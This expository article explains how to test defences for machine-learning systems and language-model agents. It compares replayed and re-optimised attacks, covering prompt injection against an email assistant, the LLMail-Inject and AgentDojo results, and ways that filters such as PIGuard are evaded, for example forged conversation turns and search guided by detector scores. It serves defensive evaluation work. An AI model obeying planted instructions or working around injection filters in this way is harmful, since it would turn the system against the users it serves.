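# Testing adversarial robustness with a black-box attacker re-optimised against the deployed system

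## What a robustness test measures and who the attacker is

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps behaving as its designers intended while somebody deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail. Ordinary reliability testing draws inputs at random and counts the errors, which works badly for rare faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker searches for the fault instead of sampling at random, and can use it repeatedly once they find it. A robustness test therefore needs a person or program to act as the attacker, and the result depends heavily on how skilled that attacker is.

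The *deployed pipeline* is everything between an input and its effect, in one fixed version. For example, when a user asks an email assistant for a summary of the morning's messages or for whatever the inbox holds about a project, software in the pipeline first fetches the relevant emails. An injection filter, which is a classifier for text meant to give the assistant orders, scores each email and removes the suspicious ones. A large language model processes the rest and either writes an answer or calls a tool, such as the one that sends mail. A final check compares the outgoing action with the operator's rules. The pipeline also includes the account's limits on which tools it can use and how many messages it can send an hour. If the operator swaps the model or changes the filter's threshold, the result is a different pipeline, and the old test results apply only to the old one.

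*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates two threats to such systems by the user's role. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get something from the model that its designer wanted it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim of an outsider who tries to turn the system away from what the user wanted, for example by getting it to forward private files. The second term has also been used more loosely. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these attacks, researchers first studied a direct form, in which the person typing overrides the developer's instructions. The indirect form, which the email assistant faces, came later. In this form, the attacker never interacts with the model and instead plants instructions in a document, review or email that the system will later retrieve.

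### Cases and the evasion rate

A test needs a unit to count. The useful one is the *case*: one attacker goal in one setting. "The assistant mails the quarter's profit forecast to an outside address while the user is asking about the budget" is a case. The same theft during a request for a summary of recent mail is another. The *evasion rate* is then a simple fraction:

evasion rate = cases in which the attacker reaches the goal through the whole pipeline ÷ all cases tested

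If a tester sets up 200 cases and the attacker wins 14, the evasion rate is 7%. Much of the literature calls this the end-to-end attack success rate (ASR).

The attacker usually gets several tries at a case, up to the *query budget*, the number of queries to the pipeline that the test allows. A case is lost if any try succeeds, so forty-nine failed emails and one that works should be recorded as one lost case, not as a 2% success rate. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend that tests of image classifiers find the most successful attack on each image before averaging over the images.

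To reach the goal, an attacker must do more than get past the filter. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition built around almost exactly this email assistant. In it, 839 participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message that its user had never asked for. An email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, it got past the defences, and it caused a call to the sending tool with the right arguments. The participants produced 208,095 distinct texts. About 29,000 triggered the tool, counting those the detectors caught, and only about 3,000 triggered it without being detected.

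The two requirements conflict. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the emails the defences caught had caused correct tool calls at a substantially higher rate than the emails that got through. This is probably because blunt orders both influence the model and trigger the filter, while wording mild enough to pass the filter often fails to influence the model. Testing only the filter or only the model therefore overcounts successful attacks, because it includes harmless texts in the first case and texts the filter would have blocked in the second.

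Those figures are shares of texts, though, and are weak evidence of the share of cases in which an attacker would succeed. Contestants kept submitting until something worked, with no penalty for failure, so even an attacker who always succeeded eventually could produce thousands of failed emails.

### Four kinds of test attack

Testers get their attacks from different places, and the differences matter more than the wording of any single attack.

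| Kind of attack | What the attacker optimised it on | What the attacker sees of the target while building it | With the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Any system, or none; the text stays the same throughout the test | Nothing | A published list of injection templates |
| Replayed | An earlier or different system, on which it once succeeded | Nothing | Emails that beat last year's assistant, sent again unchanged |
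| Transfer | A substitute system | Nothing directly, though knowledge of the target's design can shape the substitute | Emails tuned on a home-made copy of the assistant |
| Re-optimised | The deployed pipeline itself | The pipeline's response to each query | Emails rewritten in the light of what each earlier attempt achieved |

A replayed attack is a static attack that has worked before. The broader term *adaptive attack* covers any attack designed or optimised with the tested defence in mind, which includes all re-optimised attacks. A transfer attack is adaptive only if the attacker included a copy of the defence in the substitute.

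Transfer can work very well when the copy is good. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked a defence for an image classifier by training their own version of the protected model on separate data and building attacks against that copy. On a set of handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks also fooled the original, rising to 98% when they allowed slightly larger changes to the images. But they knew how the defender had trained the model, whereas an outsider attacking a commercial assistant with a proprietary filter has much less information for making a copy.

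Re-optimisation lets an attacker work without a copy of the defended system. In the procedure of Ma and colleagues, the attacker's language model proposes an injection, the defended agent processes it during ordinary user tasks, and the attacker learns how often the injection worked. The attacker's model then uses the results so far to write the next candidate. This is a *black-box attacker*, one who can submit inputs and observe outputs but has no access to weights or gradients. The *feedback signal* is what the attacker learns from each query. It can be a numerical score, a notice that the filter blocked something, or, as here, only the injection's success rate. Ma and colleagues do not tell their attacker which defence is running, but the search still adapts to it because every candidate goes through the live defence.

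The *static-to-adaptive gap* is the evasion rate under adaptive attack minus the rate under static attack, measured with the same pipeline and the same cases. If old templates succeed in 2% of cases and a fresh adaptive search succeeds in 30%, the gap is 28 percentage points, and a tester who ran only the templates would miss nearly all of the evasions the search found.

### Why the attacker moves second

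The operator of the email assistant has to commit to a design before anyone can attack it. The attacker can then take their time studying the system and pick its weakest spot. Security engineers have assumed this order since the nineteenth century, and have also assumed that the attacker knows how the system works.

The classic statement is in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), where the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code books and mechanical devices, but not the key, which correspondents can change at will. He reasoned that if many people in the field hold the apparatus, any engagement involving one of them may reveal it to the enemy. The mathematician Claude Shannon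 later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, that security should rest on the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public.

Kerckhoffs also answered an objection that is still raised in other forms. Some authorities of his time held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in the field soon become outdated. He replied that many messages stay important for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message under the same key. Similarly, whoever finds a working attack on a deployed assistant can use it on every user until the operator changes something.

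Carlini and colleagues extended the principle to machine learning, including black-box attacks. A defender may withhold the weights but should not count on the method staying secret. The researchers allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and nobody can work them out by querying the system. Fresh randomness at every query qualifies, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The LLMail-Inject organisers chose what to disclose in much the same way. They told contestants how each defence worked and pointed them to the published descriptions, but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around untrusted text and the sending tool's name, which they gave a random suffix.

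A robustness test checks the claim that a motivated attacker will fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept tests with old attacks as a bare minimum and give them very little weight beyond that. A defence that fails against old attacks is useless, but passing isn't enough, even though most real attackers may well be lazy and send whatever worked elsewhere. A single working attack breaks a defence, so its designer has to show that no attack works, and the designer's own failed attempts are only as convincing as the effort behind them.

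### Image defences that did not last

Researchers learned most of this from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is typically an image that an attacker has changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker with access to the weights normally makes one by computing which small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error, making that change and repeating. From about 2016, many papers proposed defences, and three studies later re-examined them.

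Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images, from seven papers, and evaded all ten. One method retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner built on the undefended model. When they ran the same attack program on the defended model, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. Another detector, which measured how much the classifier's outputs varied under random disturbance, was harder to evade. It still caught 60% of the examples from their first adapted attack. They worked out why the search was stalling, changed the quantity it was optimising, and reached 98% success. They considered this detector the only one of the ten not completely broken, because the attack needed noticeably larger changes to the images.

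A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal an attacker uses to choose the direction of each step. This stopped the usual method of finding weak spots from working but left the weak spots in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence, which recoded pixel values before classification, had kept accuracy at 80% under its designers' own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced it to 30%, below what the underlying training method achieves without the recoding.

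By 2020 nearly everybody who proposed a defence was testing it with adaptive attacks, up from almost nobody in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. The original tests had often fallen short because defenders reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which suggests that a search program cannot do the whole job.

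According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training (training the classifier on attacks as they are generated) remains robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other types of attack. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes too small for the eye to detect.

Most of these attacks used the weights, but spoiling the target's gradients does not hinder a black-box attacker who never uses them. Against the pixel-recoding defence, even examples built on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% left by the designers' white-box attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength. Testers of language-model defences have been slower to adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that most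 still either reuse a fixed set of prompts that once worked on some earlier model, or run a generic attack program without fitting it to the defence being tested.

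## Why attacks built for an earlier model make a defence look robust

An operator who replaces the model behind an email assistant often has a file of emails that successfully attacked the old model. Sending them to the new pipeline takes almost no effort, and if they all fail, the new version looks much safer. The new pipeline may be harder to attack, or the emails may have failed only because they were tailored to the old model.

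It helps to write down what each test measures. Call the attack algorithm A, the old system g and the new pipeline f. Given a system and a case c, the algorithm searches for an attack and returns the best one it finds. So A(g, c) is an attack built on the old system, and A(f, c) is an attack for the same case built on the new one. Let S(f, x, c) be 1 if attack x reaches the goal of case c through pipeline f, and 0 if it fails. Summing over n cases:

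replay rate = (1/n) × Σ S(f, A(g, c), c)

re-optimised rate = (1/n) × Σ S(f, A(f, c), c)

Both rates measure success on f. They differ only in which system the algorithm queried during its search. The operator needs the re-optimised rate, because a real attacker will optimise against f. The re-optimised rate minus the replay rate is the static-to-adaptive gap for this algorithm.

### Old attacks give a floor

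A re-optimised search can do worse than replay if it starts from scratch and runs out of queries before it finds the attacks that earlier attackers had already found. To prevent this, the search can try the old attack A(g, c) first for each case and keep it if it works. If outcomes are deterministic, the search then succeeds in every case where replay does, so the replay rate is only a lower bound on the re-optimised evasion rate.

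Randomness weakens this guarantee. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same email can work once and fail the next time. If the tester counts a case as lost when any try succeeds, a seeded search still has at least as good a chance as a single replay, but it can do worse in a particular run through bad luck.

The guarantee no longer holds if the search must choose one final attack for the tester to run again. Suppose an old email works 30% of the time, and the search also writes fifty new versions that each work 10% of the time. It tries each email once and picks at random among those that succeeded. About five of the new versions will succeed by luck, so the search will usually pick one of those, and its final choice will work only about 11% of the time.

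Turning off random word choice doesn't fully remove the variation between runs. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that alters a language model's internal activations while it processes retrieved text. Although the models in its tests always chose the most probable next word, success rates on the same undefended cases ranged from 43.2% to 48.9% across repeated runs.

### Two detectors and one old attack

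Replayed attacks can fail completely against a new detector that is no harder to evade than the old one. In a small example, an old and a new detector each compute a weighted sum of an input's features and flag the input if the sum is above a threshold. The margin is the amount above the threshold, and one malicious input has a margin of 1.0 on both detectors.

The attacker can shift the input's features a chosen distance in any direction. Both weight vectors have length 1, so a step directly against a detector's weights lowers that detector's margin by the step's length. The two vectors are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), so the same step lowers the other detector's margin by only half as much.

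| Attacker's step | Margin on the old detector | Margin on the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 against the old weights | −0.2 (evades) | 0.4 (flagged) |
| 1.0 against the new weights | 0.5 (flagged) | 0.0 (evades) |

If a tester repeats this with a hundred inputs that have the same margins, the replayed attack succeeds on 0% of them and the re-optimised attack on 100%. The new detector could even be weaker than the old one, and the replay test would not show it. If the input's margin on the new detector were only 0.7, a step of 0.7 would evade it. The old attack would still fail, because it lowers the new margin by 0.6 and leaves the input 0.1 above the threshold.

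A step against the old weights evades the new detector only if its length times the cosine between the old and new weights is at least the new margin. For a step of 1.2 and a margin of 1.0, the cosine must be at least about 0.83. Below that, the replay rate drops from 100% to 0%, while a fresh attack takes the same effort as before. A longer step would transfer better. At a cosine of 0.5, a step of 2.0 against the old weights evades both detectors, but an attacker who only had to beat the old one had no reason to take a step that long.

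Image classifiers are not usually linear, but their gradients play a similar role to the weights in this example. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers and found that the higher the cosine between their gradients, the more similar the image changes that worked best against each. The cosine is only a relative measure of transfer, because the size of the target's gradients also matters, and the example above fixes that size at 1. Text attacks lack this simple geometry, so the example shows what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how large the error will be for an email assistant.

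### Attackers kept what beat the old system

A file of successful attacks is a selected sample, because the attackers tried many emails and kept only the ones that worked. Those emails exploit the weaknesses of the system they were tested on. Some of those weaknesses disappear when the operator changes the model, even if the new model has just as many weaknesses of its own.

Data from the LLMail-Inject contest show how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. In the contest's first phase, each level that involved retrieving emails ran on two models with the same defence. Russinovich searched the released submissions for emails that had succeeded on one model and that the same team had also sent, word for word, to the other. Of these 307 resubmissions, 44 (14.3%) succeeded on the second model.

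An email that worked on both models counts twice in that figure, once in each direction. Counting each pair of submissions once gives 22 out of 285, or 7.7%. The 14.3% is closer to what a tester wants to know, which is the chance that an attack that has already worked will work again.

The success rate of resubmitted attacks varied widely with the defence. Under spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, 4 of 88 succeeded (4.5%). When a language model judge screened for attacks, 14 of 36 succeeded (38.9%). One plausible reason is that a separate judge stays in place when the assistant's model changes, so text that got past it before still does. Spotlighting depends on how the assistant's own model treats the marked text, which changes with the model.

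These figures are seriously limited because, as Russinovich points out, contestants chose which emails to send again. The second model was therefore not systematically tested against all the successful attacks. If teams mostly sent again the emails they thought most likely to work, the rate for the whole collection would be lower.

Russinovich also replayed the contest's winning emails on models that no contestant had targeted. The 2,018 distinct emails made 2,052 trials because some had beaten more than one level. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model without CounterSteer or any other added defence, 128 trials succeeded (6.2%). On Qwen3-30B, 117 of 1,537 succeeded (7.6%).

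Between 90% and 97% of the few successes on both models came from emails that imitated the format of a conversation, with forged turns or tool calls. Most emails in the collection used encodings and other disguises to get past detectors, and these worked only about 0.4% of the time. Attackers had designed them to evade filters that were no longer there, as one would expect if selection for the old system explains much of the drop in success.

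Some replayed attacks failed because the contest's prompts warned the assistant not to follow instructions in emails. In a sample of 256 trials, removing those warnings raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. A replay success rate thus depends on parts of the pipeline that a tester may not consider part of the defence.

A defence also deserves no credit for stopping a replayed attack that would have failed anyway. None of the 2,052 trials succeeded with CounterSteer switched on, but 1,924 of them had failed without it, so the defence could have stopped only the remaining 128.

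### Training on the test attacks

Operators usually respond to a known attack by adding it to the filter's training data or rewriting the system prompt until the attack stops working. If they then test with the same attack, they are testing the defence on a case it has already been adjusted to handle. In an extreme case, a filter could block every known malicious email by exact match. The success rate of replayed attacks would be zero, but an attacker could get past the filter by changing a word.

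Training a model on a wider range of attacks is much better than this, but the same problem can remain. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on a standard set of static injections and on new injections from an attacking model that had learned by trial and error what worked. The trained model resisted the kinds of attack it had seen. But on one family of attacks left out of the training, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a fresh search reached 40.0%.

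He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Once the attacking model found a formulation that worked, it kept producing close variants of it, and most of the new examples followed two templates. A replay test made from those examples would have given an excellent score.

The training did help. The average success rate of the static attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the search's success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The search figures come from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so they aren't comparable with the static ones. Replaying the training attacks would therefore have exaggerated a real improvement.

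A defence can also become fitted to old attacks without being trained on them, if its designer uses them to choose between versions. While developing CounterSteer, Russinovich had a rival configuration that let through 6.3% of one type of attack, compared with 12.6% for the existing version. On a fresh set of 24 attacks, the rival let through four (16.7%) and the existing version let through one (4.2%). With so few cases, the reversal may be partly due to chance, but the rival's apparent advantage had vanished, and it also did worse on two other test sets.

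A new search can also make a defence look robust if its range is too narrow. One of Russinovich's searches succeeded in only 1 of 18 samples against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model. But the search could only choose among framings of the request that were already in SecAlign's training data. The result is evidence of robustness to those framings, but it doesn't show how SecAlign would do against others.

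### One try against many

Even if old attacks suited the new pipeline perfectly and nobody had trained on them, a fixed list would usually get fewer tries at each case than a search does. Suppose every try has the same probability p of success, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack email has a 2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends ten has an 18% chance of at least one success. The chance is slightly better than even with 35 emails and 87% with 100. A pipeline that looks 98% safe against one email will therefore usually fail against a hundred, even if the attacker learns nothing between tries and the later emails are no better than the first.

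The formula works less well when some samples are much easier to attack than others. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 samples, again with CounterSteer switched on. When the goal was to make the assistant call a tool of the attacker's choosing, 0.7% of tries worked. The formula predicts that at least one wording would work on about 16% of samples. That happened on three of the 18 (17%), although three successes are too few to confirm the prediction. When the goal was to slip the attacker's value into a legitimate tool call, 30.3% of tries worked. The formula predicts that at least one wording would work on practically every sample, but that happened on only 13 of the 18, because the successes were concentrated in the easier samples.

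People don't seem to run out of working attacks quickly either. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model throughout the competition. Contestants could move between models and scenarios, so this doesn't show what would happen if they kept working on a single case. But it does suggest that a test with few attempts will miss many attacks that a longer one would find.

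Testers can separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of adaptation by giving the old attacks the same query budget as the search. If both get a hundred tries per case, the number of tries can't explain any difference in their results. Without that control, a tester may credit adaptation with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### When old attacks still work

Replayed attacks sometimes do well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another public competition, in which attacks worked best on the models they were designed for but often worked on others too. This suggests that many models share weaknesses. However, transfer rates measured in competitions may be somewhat too high. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* notes that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. An attack adapted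 this way has partly been fitted to both models.

How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it first worked on. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how many of the tasks that an attacker could hijack on one model could also be hijacked on another. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model in the comparison, carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1.

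This makes the usual replay test less reliable. Operators normally upgrade from a weaker model to a stronger one, and attacks transfer poorly in that direction. If an operator has to borrow attacks, the most robust system available is a better source than the previous model.

Similar training can also give different systems similar weak spots. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined purifiers, which try to clean adversarial changes out of an image before a classifier processes it. Attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, even though the others included methods as different as blurring, compression and image-generating models. The attacker built these attacks on a substitute pipeline containing the same classifier as the target, an advantage that an outsider might lack.

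Attacks transferred much less well between classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Wang and colleagues measured the success of attacks built on the target and of attacks borrowed from another classifier. These measurements correspond to the re-optimised and replay rates, except that the attacker could use the weights. Across four adversarially trained classifiers, borrowed attacks succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as attacks built on the target. A tester who relied on borrowed attacks would have underestimated the evasion rate by a factor of three to ten, even though the defences were similar.

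The error was far larger when only one of the two models had a defence. The researchers took two classifiers with the same architecture and gave one ordinary training and the other adversarial training. Attacks built on the ordinary classifier fooled it every time, but despite the shared architecture they fooled the defended one on only 0.4% of images. Attacks built on the defended classifier itself fooled it on 32.2%.

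The size of the permitted change also affects how well attacks seem to transfer, as the step length did in the example with two detectors. When Wang and colleagues cut the maximum change to each pixel from 16 to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the best attack's average transfer rate between ordinary classifiers fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. They suspect that large changes often succeed just by damaging the image, in which case a high transfer rate is poor evidence of a shared weakness.

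Researchers have often underestimated how well attacks transfer because they built them on the wrong substitute model. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 image classifiers. Against defended targets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best attack from an undefended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.61 percentage points. The best attack from a defended substitute lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the factor was 2.15.

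The substitute needed a defence, but not an especially robust one. Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between how well a defended substitute resisted attack and how well attacks built on it transferred. An operator's file of old attacks often dates from before the present defence existed, so a replay test using that file resembles the undefended condition in this experiment and probably errs in the same direction.

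An attacker can also make a substitute model more like the target using only harmless requests. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He found that jailbreaks transfer better when they work more strongly on the source model and when the two models' internal representations of text are more similar. When they trained source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts, jailbreaks built on those models transferred better. An operator who watches only for suspicious queries would miss this preparation.

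Fenaux and colleagues argue that transfer attacks are the most realistic threat, because an operator can largely stop query-based attacks by limiting how often each user can query the target. If the limit holds, a re-optimised test with thousands of queries would exaggerate the danger. But the limit would have to be tight, because a few dozen queries can be enough, and an attacker with several accounts may get them quickly. A tester can measure how far an attacker gets with the account limits switched on.

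## How large the error has been

In published tests of language-model defences, the static-to-adaptive gap ranges from below zero to more than 90 percentage points. Part of that spread reflects real differences between defences, because some depend on recognising familiar wording and others don't. The rest comes from how researchers set up their tests: which model they put behind the defence, which cases they count, how long they let the attacker search and what the attacker can see.

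Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do simulated errands, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The errands are grouped into four suites, Banking, Slack, Travel and Workspace. Each case pairs one user task with one attacker goal, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also supplies static attacks, whose text is fixed. The usual one is a template written to look like an important message from the user to the assistant.

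### Twelve defences against a well-informed attacker

Nasr and colleagues found the largest gaps, in a paper published at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero.

A search program attacked eight of the twelve defences on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. One of the eight was MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in retrieved material. Its designers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. On the 80 cases, the static template succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%. The gap on the same cases is therefore 91 percentage points, slightly less than the 94 points between the designers' figure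 and the search result.

The headline result for Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, needs a larger correction. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and their search more than 95%. But the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the static attack template. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the model, Spotlighting barely helped even against that template, which succeeded in 28% of cases with the defence and 30% without it. The search succeeded in 99% of cases with Spotlighting on the same model.

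A good static score can also be due to the model alone. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the template failed in every case, both with no defence and with each of seven defences. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 75% with the PromptGuard filter, 49% with the PIGuard filter and 47% with Spotlighting. A tester who ran only the template would have given all eight set-ups a perfect score, missing both the model's weakness and that two of the defences lowered the search's success rate by more than 25 points.

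The filter results depend on unusually rich feedback. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker each detector's confidence score and told it whether the detector had flagged the text, which an outsider would rarely learn. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the model, the results were:

| Filter | Static template | Search with detector scores |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
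| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

Only PIGuard started from a perfect static score. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that removes so much harmless material will stop some attacks simply because it leaves the agent little to act on.

A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs. In one test with Llama-3.3 70B as the model, the static template succeeded in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% without any information about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The search therefore gained 53 points over the template without inside knowledge, and knowing the design added another 19.

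The other four defences faced different tests. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) was tried against two jailbreak defences. It succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. But the attacker's reward included the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's desired output, which somebody who sees only finished text can't observe. For Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word, the researchers measured accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, which is not an evasion rate.

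Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power. Their figures are good evidence that the original tests were too weak, but they don't reliably estimate how often an ordinary outsider would succeed against a complete deployed pipeline.

### An attacker who sees only successes

Ma and colleagues' attacker has much less information, because it learns only how often each injection worked. It has six rounds of rewriting to find one text that works across several user tasks, since someone who plants an injection in a hotel review can't know what the next user will ask for.

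The evaluation covered ten defences on five models, using 389 AgentDojo cases from the Banking, Slack and Travel suites. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard's evasion rate rose from 0.0% under the static template to 28.0% under the search. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model that deletes suspected injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI. It stayed low for Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call during a task, at 8.2% under the template and 7.7% under the search.

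These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues reported. PIGuard's 28.0% was the highest of its results on the five models. On the other four, the search got past it in 10.5% of cases with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% with GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The template's success rate was zero on all five. Even without a defence, the template succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases and the search in only 1.8%.

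Larger models can still show a gap. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, PIGuard again stopped every static attack, but the search succeeded in 8.2% of cases. According to Ma and colleagues, that is a higher rate than the static template achieved against the same model with no filter. PIGuard also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Some of the gaps are negative. Against Gemini-2.5-Flash with no defence, the template succeeded in 50.4% of cases and the search in 34.7%. The search can do worse because the benchmark requires it to return a newly written text, even if one of the existing attacks it started from, such as the template, worked better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to isolate what new writing adds. A real attacker could keep the old text, so the static rate is still only a lower bound on a real attacker's success rate.

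An adaptive attack can also be weak. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same number of trial runs as their own attack. The best of the four succeeded in 5.7% of cases against DataFilter, less than half the rate of the static template. A tester who used one of them would have concluded that adaptation made attacks on DataFilter less effective. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier attacks, whose designers had used larger budgets, but a tester with limited money could easily restrict them in the same way.

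### Why PIGuard scored 71% in one test and 28% in another

The two PIGuard results come from different attackers, models and cases. In the 71% test, the attacker could use up to 800 queries on a single case and fit the text to it. In the 28% test, the attacker had six rounds and needed one text to work for several user tasks.

The models also differed in how vulnerable they were without a filter. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every case against undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro, while Ma and colleagues' search succeeded in 52.4% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini. Relative to these baselines, PIGuard reduced the attacker's success by 29% in the first test and 47% in the second. These reductions are closer to each other than the raw success rates with PIGuard are.

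The contrast would have been larger, at 71% against about 11%, if Ma and colleagues had left out the Banking suite, as Nasr and colleagues did because they considered it less realistic. The 28.0% represents 109 successes in 389 cases, and 81 of those successes came from Banking. On Slack and Travel, which both teams used, the rate was 28 out of 245, or 11.4%.

Access to detector scores can explain at most part of the difference. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the evasion rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The rewriting model concentrated on getting past the filter and produced texts too mild to influence the agent. Doubling the rounds from six to twelve raised the rate to 30.8%, so a modestly larger budget doesn't eliminate the difference either.

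The stronger search's success more likely came from its greater length, its freedom to fit each text to one case, and the model than from human experts' feedback, which Ma and colleagues also suggest helped. Nasr and colleagues describe their automated search as running without human guidance, and they report their human contestants separately.

An operator can treat the 28% as a reasonable warning about an outsider with little information and a small budget, and the 71% as an indication of how much worse the result could be against a patient, well-informed attacker. Neither number is a fixed property of PIGuard, so an operator can't simply copy it into a risk assessment for a different assistant.

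### The error grows when users delegate more

The same defence can appear much stronger or weaker depending on what users ask for. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside material. In some tasks, the user specifies both the action and its details. In others, the user specifies the action but leaves some details to a document, such as a request to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. A few tasks leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list.

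With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the static template failed in all three groups. The search succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where a detail was missing and 54.2% where the action itself was left open. Filters like PIGuard look for text that sounds like a command. If the user has already told the agent to act on whatever a document contains, the attacker doesn't need a command and can write something that looks like ordinary business data.

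The last group is small, with 24 cases from four user tasks, so its exact rate is uncertain. It also makes up only 6% of the 389 cases, so an assistant whose users mostly hand over whole to-do lists could have a much higher evasion rate than the overall 28.0%, even with the same model, filter and attacker.

### A comparison with unequal denominators

He et al. report what looks like one of the clearest gaps between static and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B and recorded the highest success rate of any static attack and of any adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged across the defences, the highest rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. In a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 points higher.

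The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 of them because searching takes a lot of compute. The researchers picked those 40 from cases in which the undefended model had already obeyed at least one simple static attack, so almost any attack, old or new, should do better on them than on the full 420.

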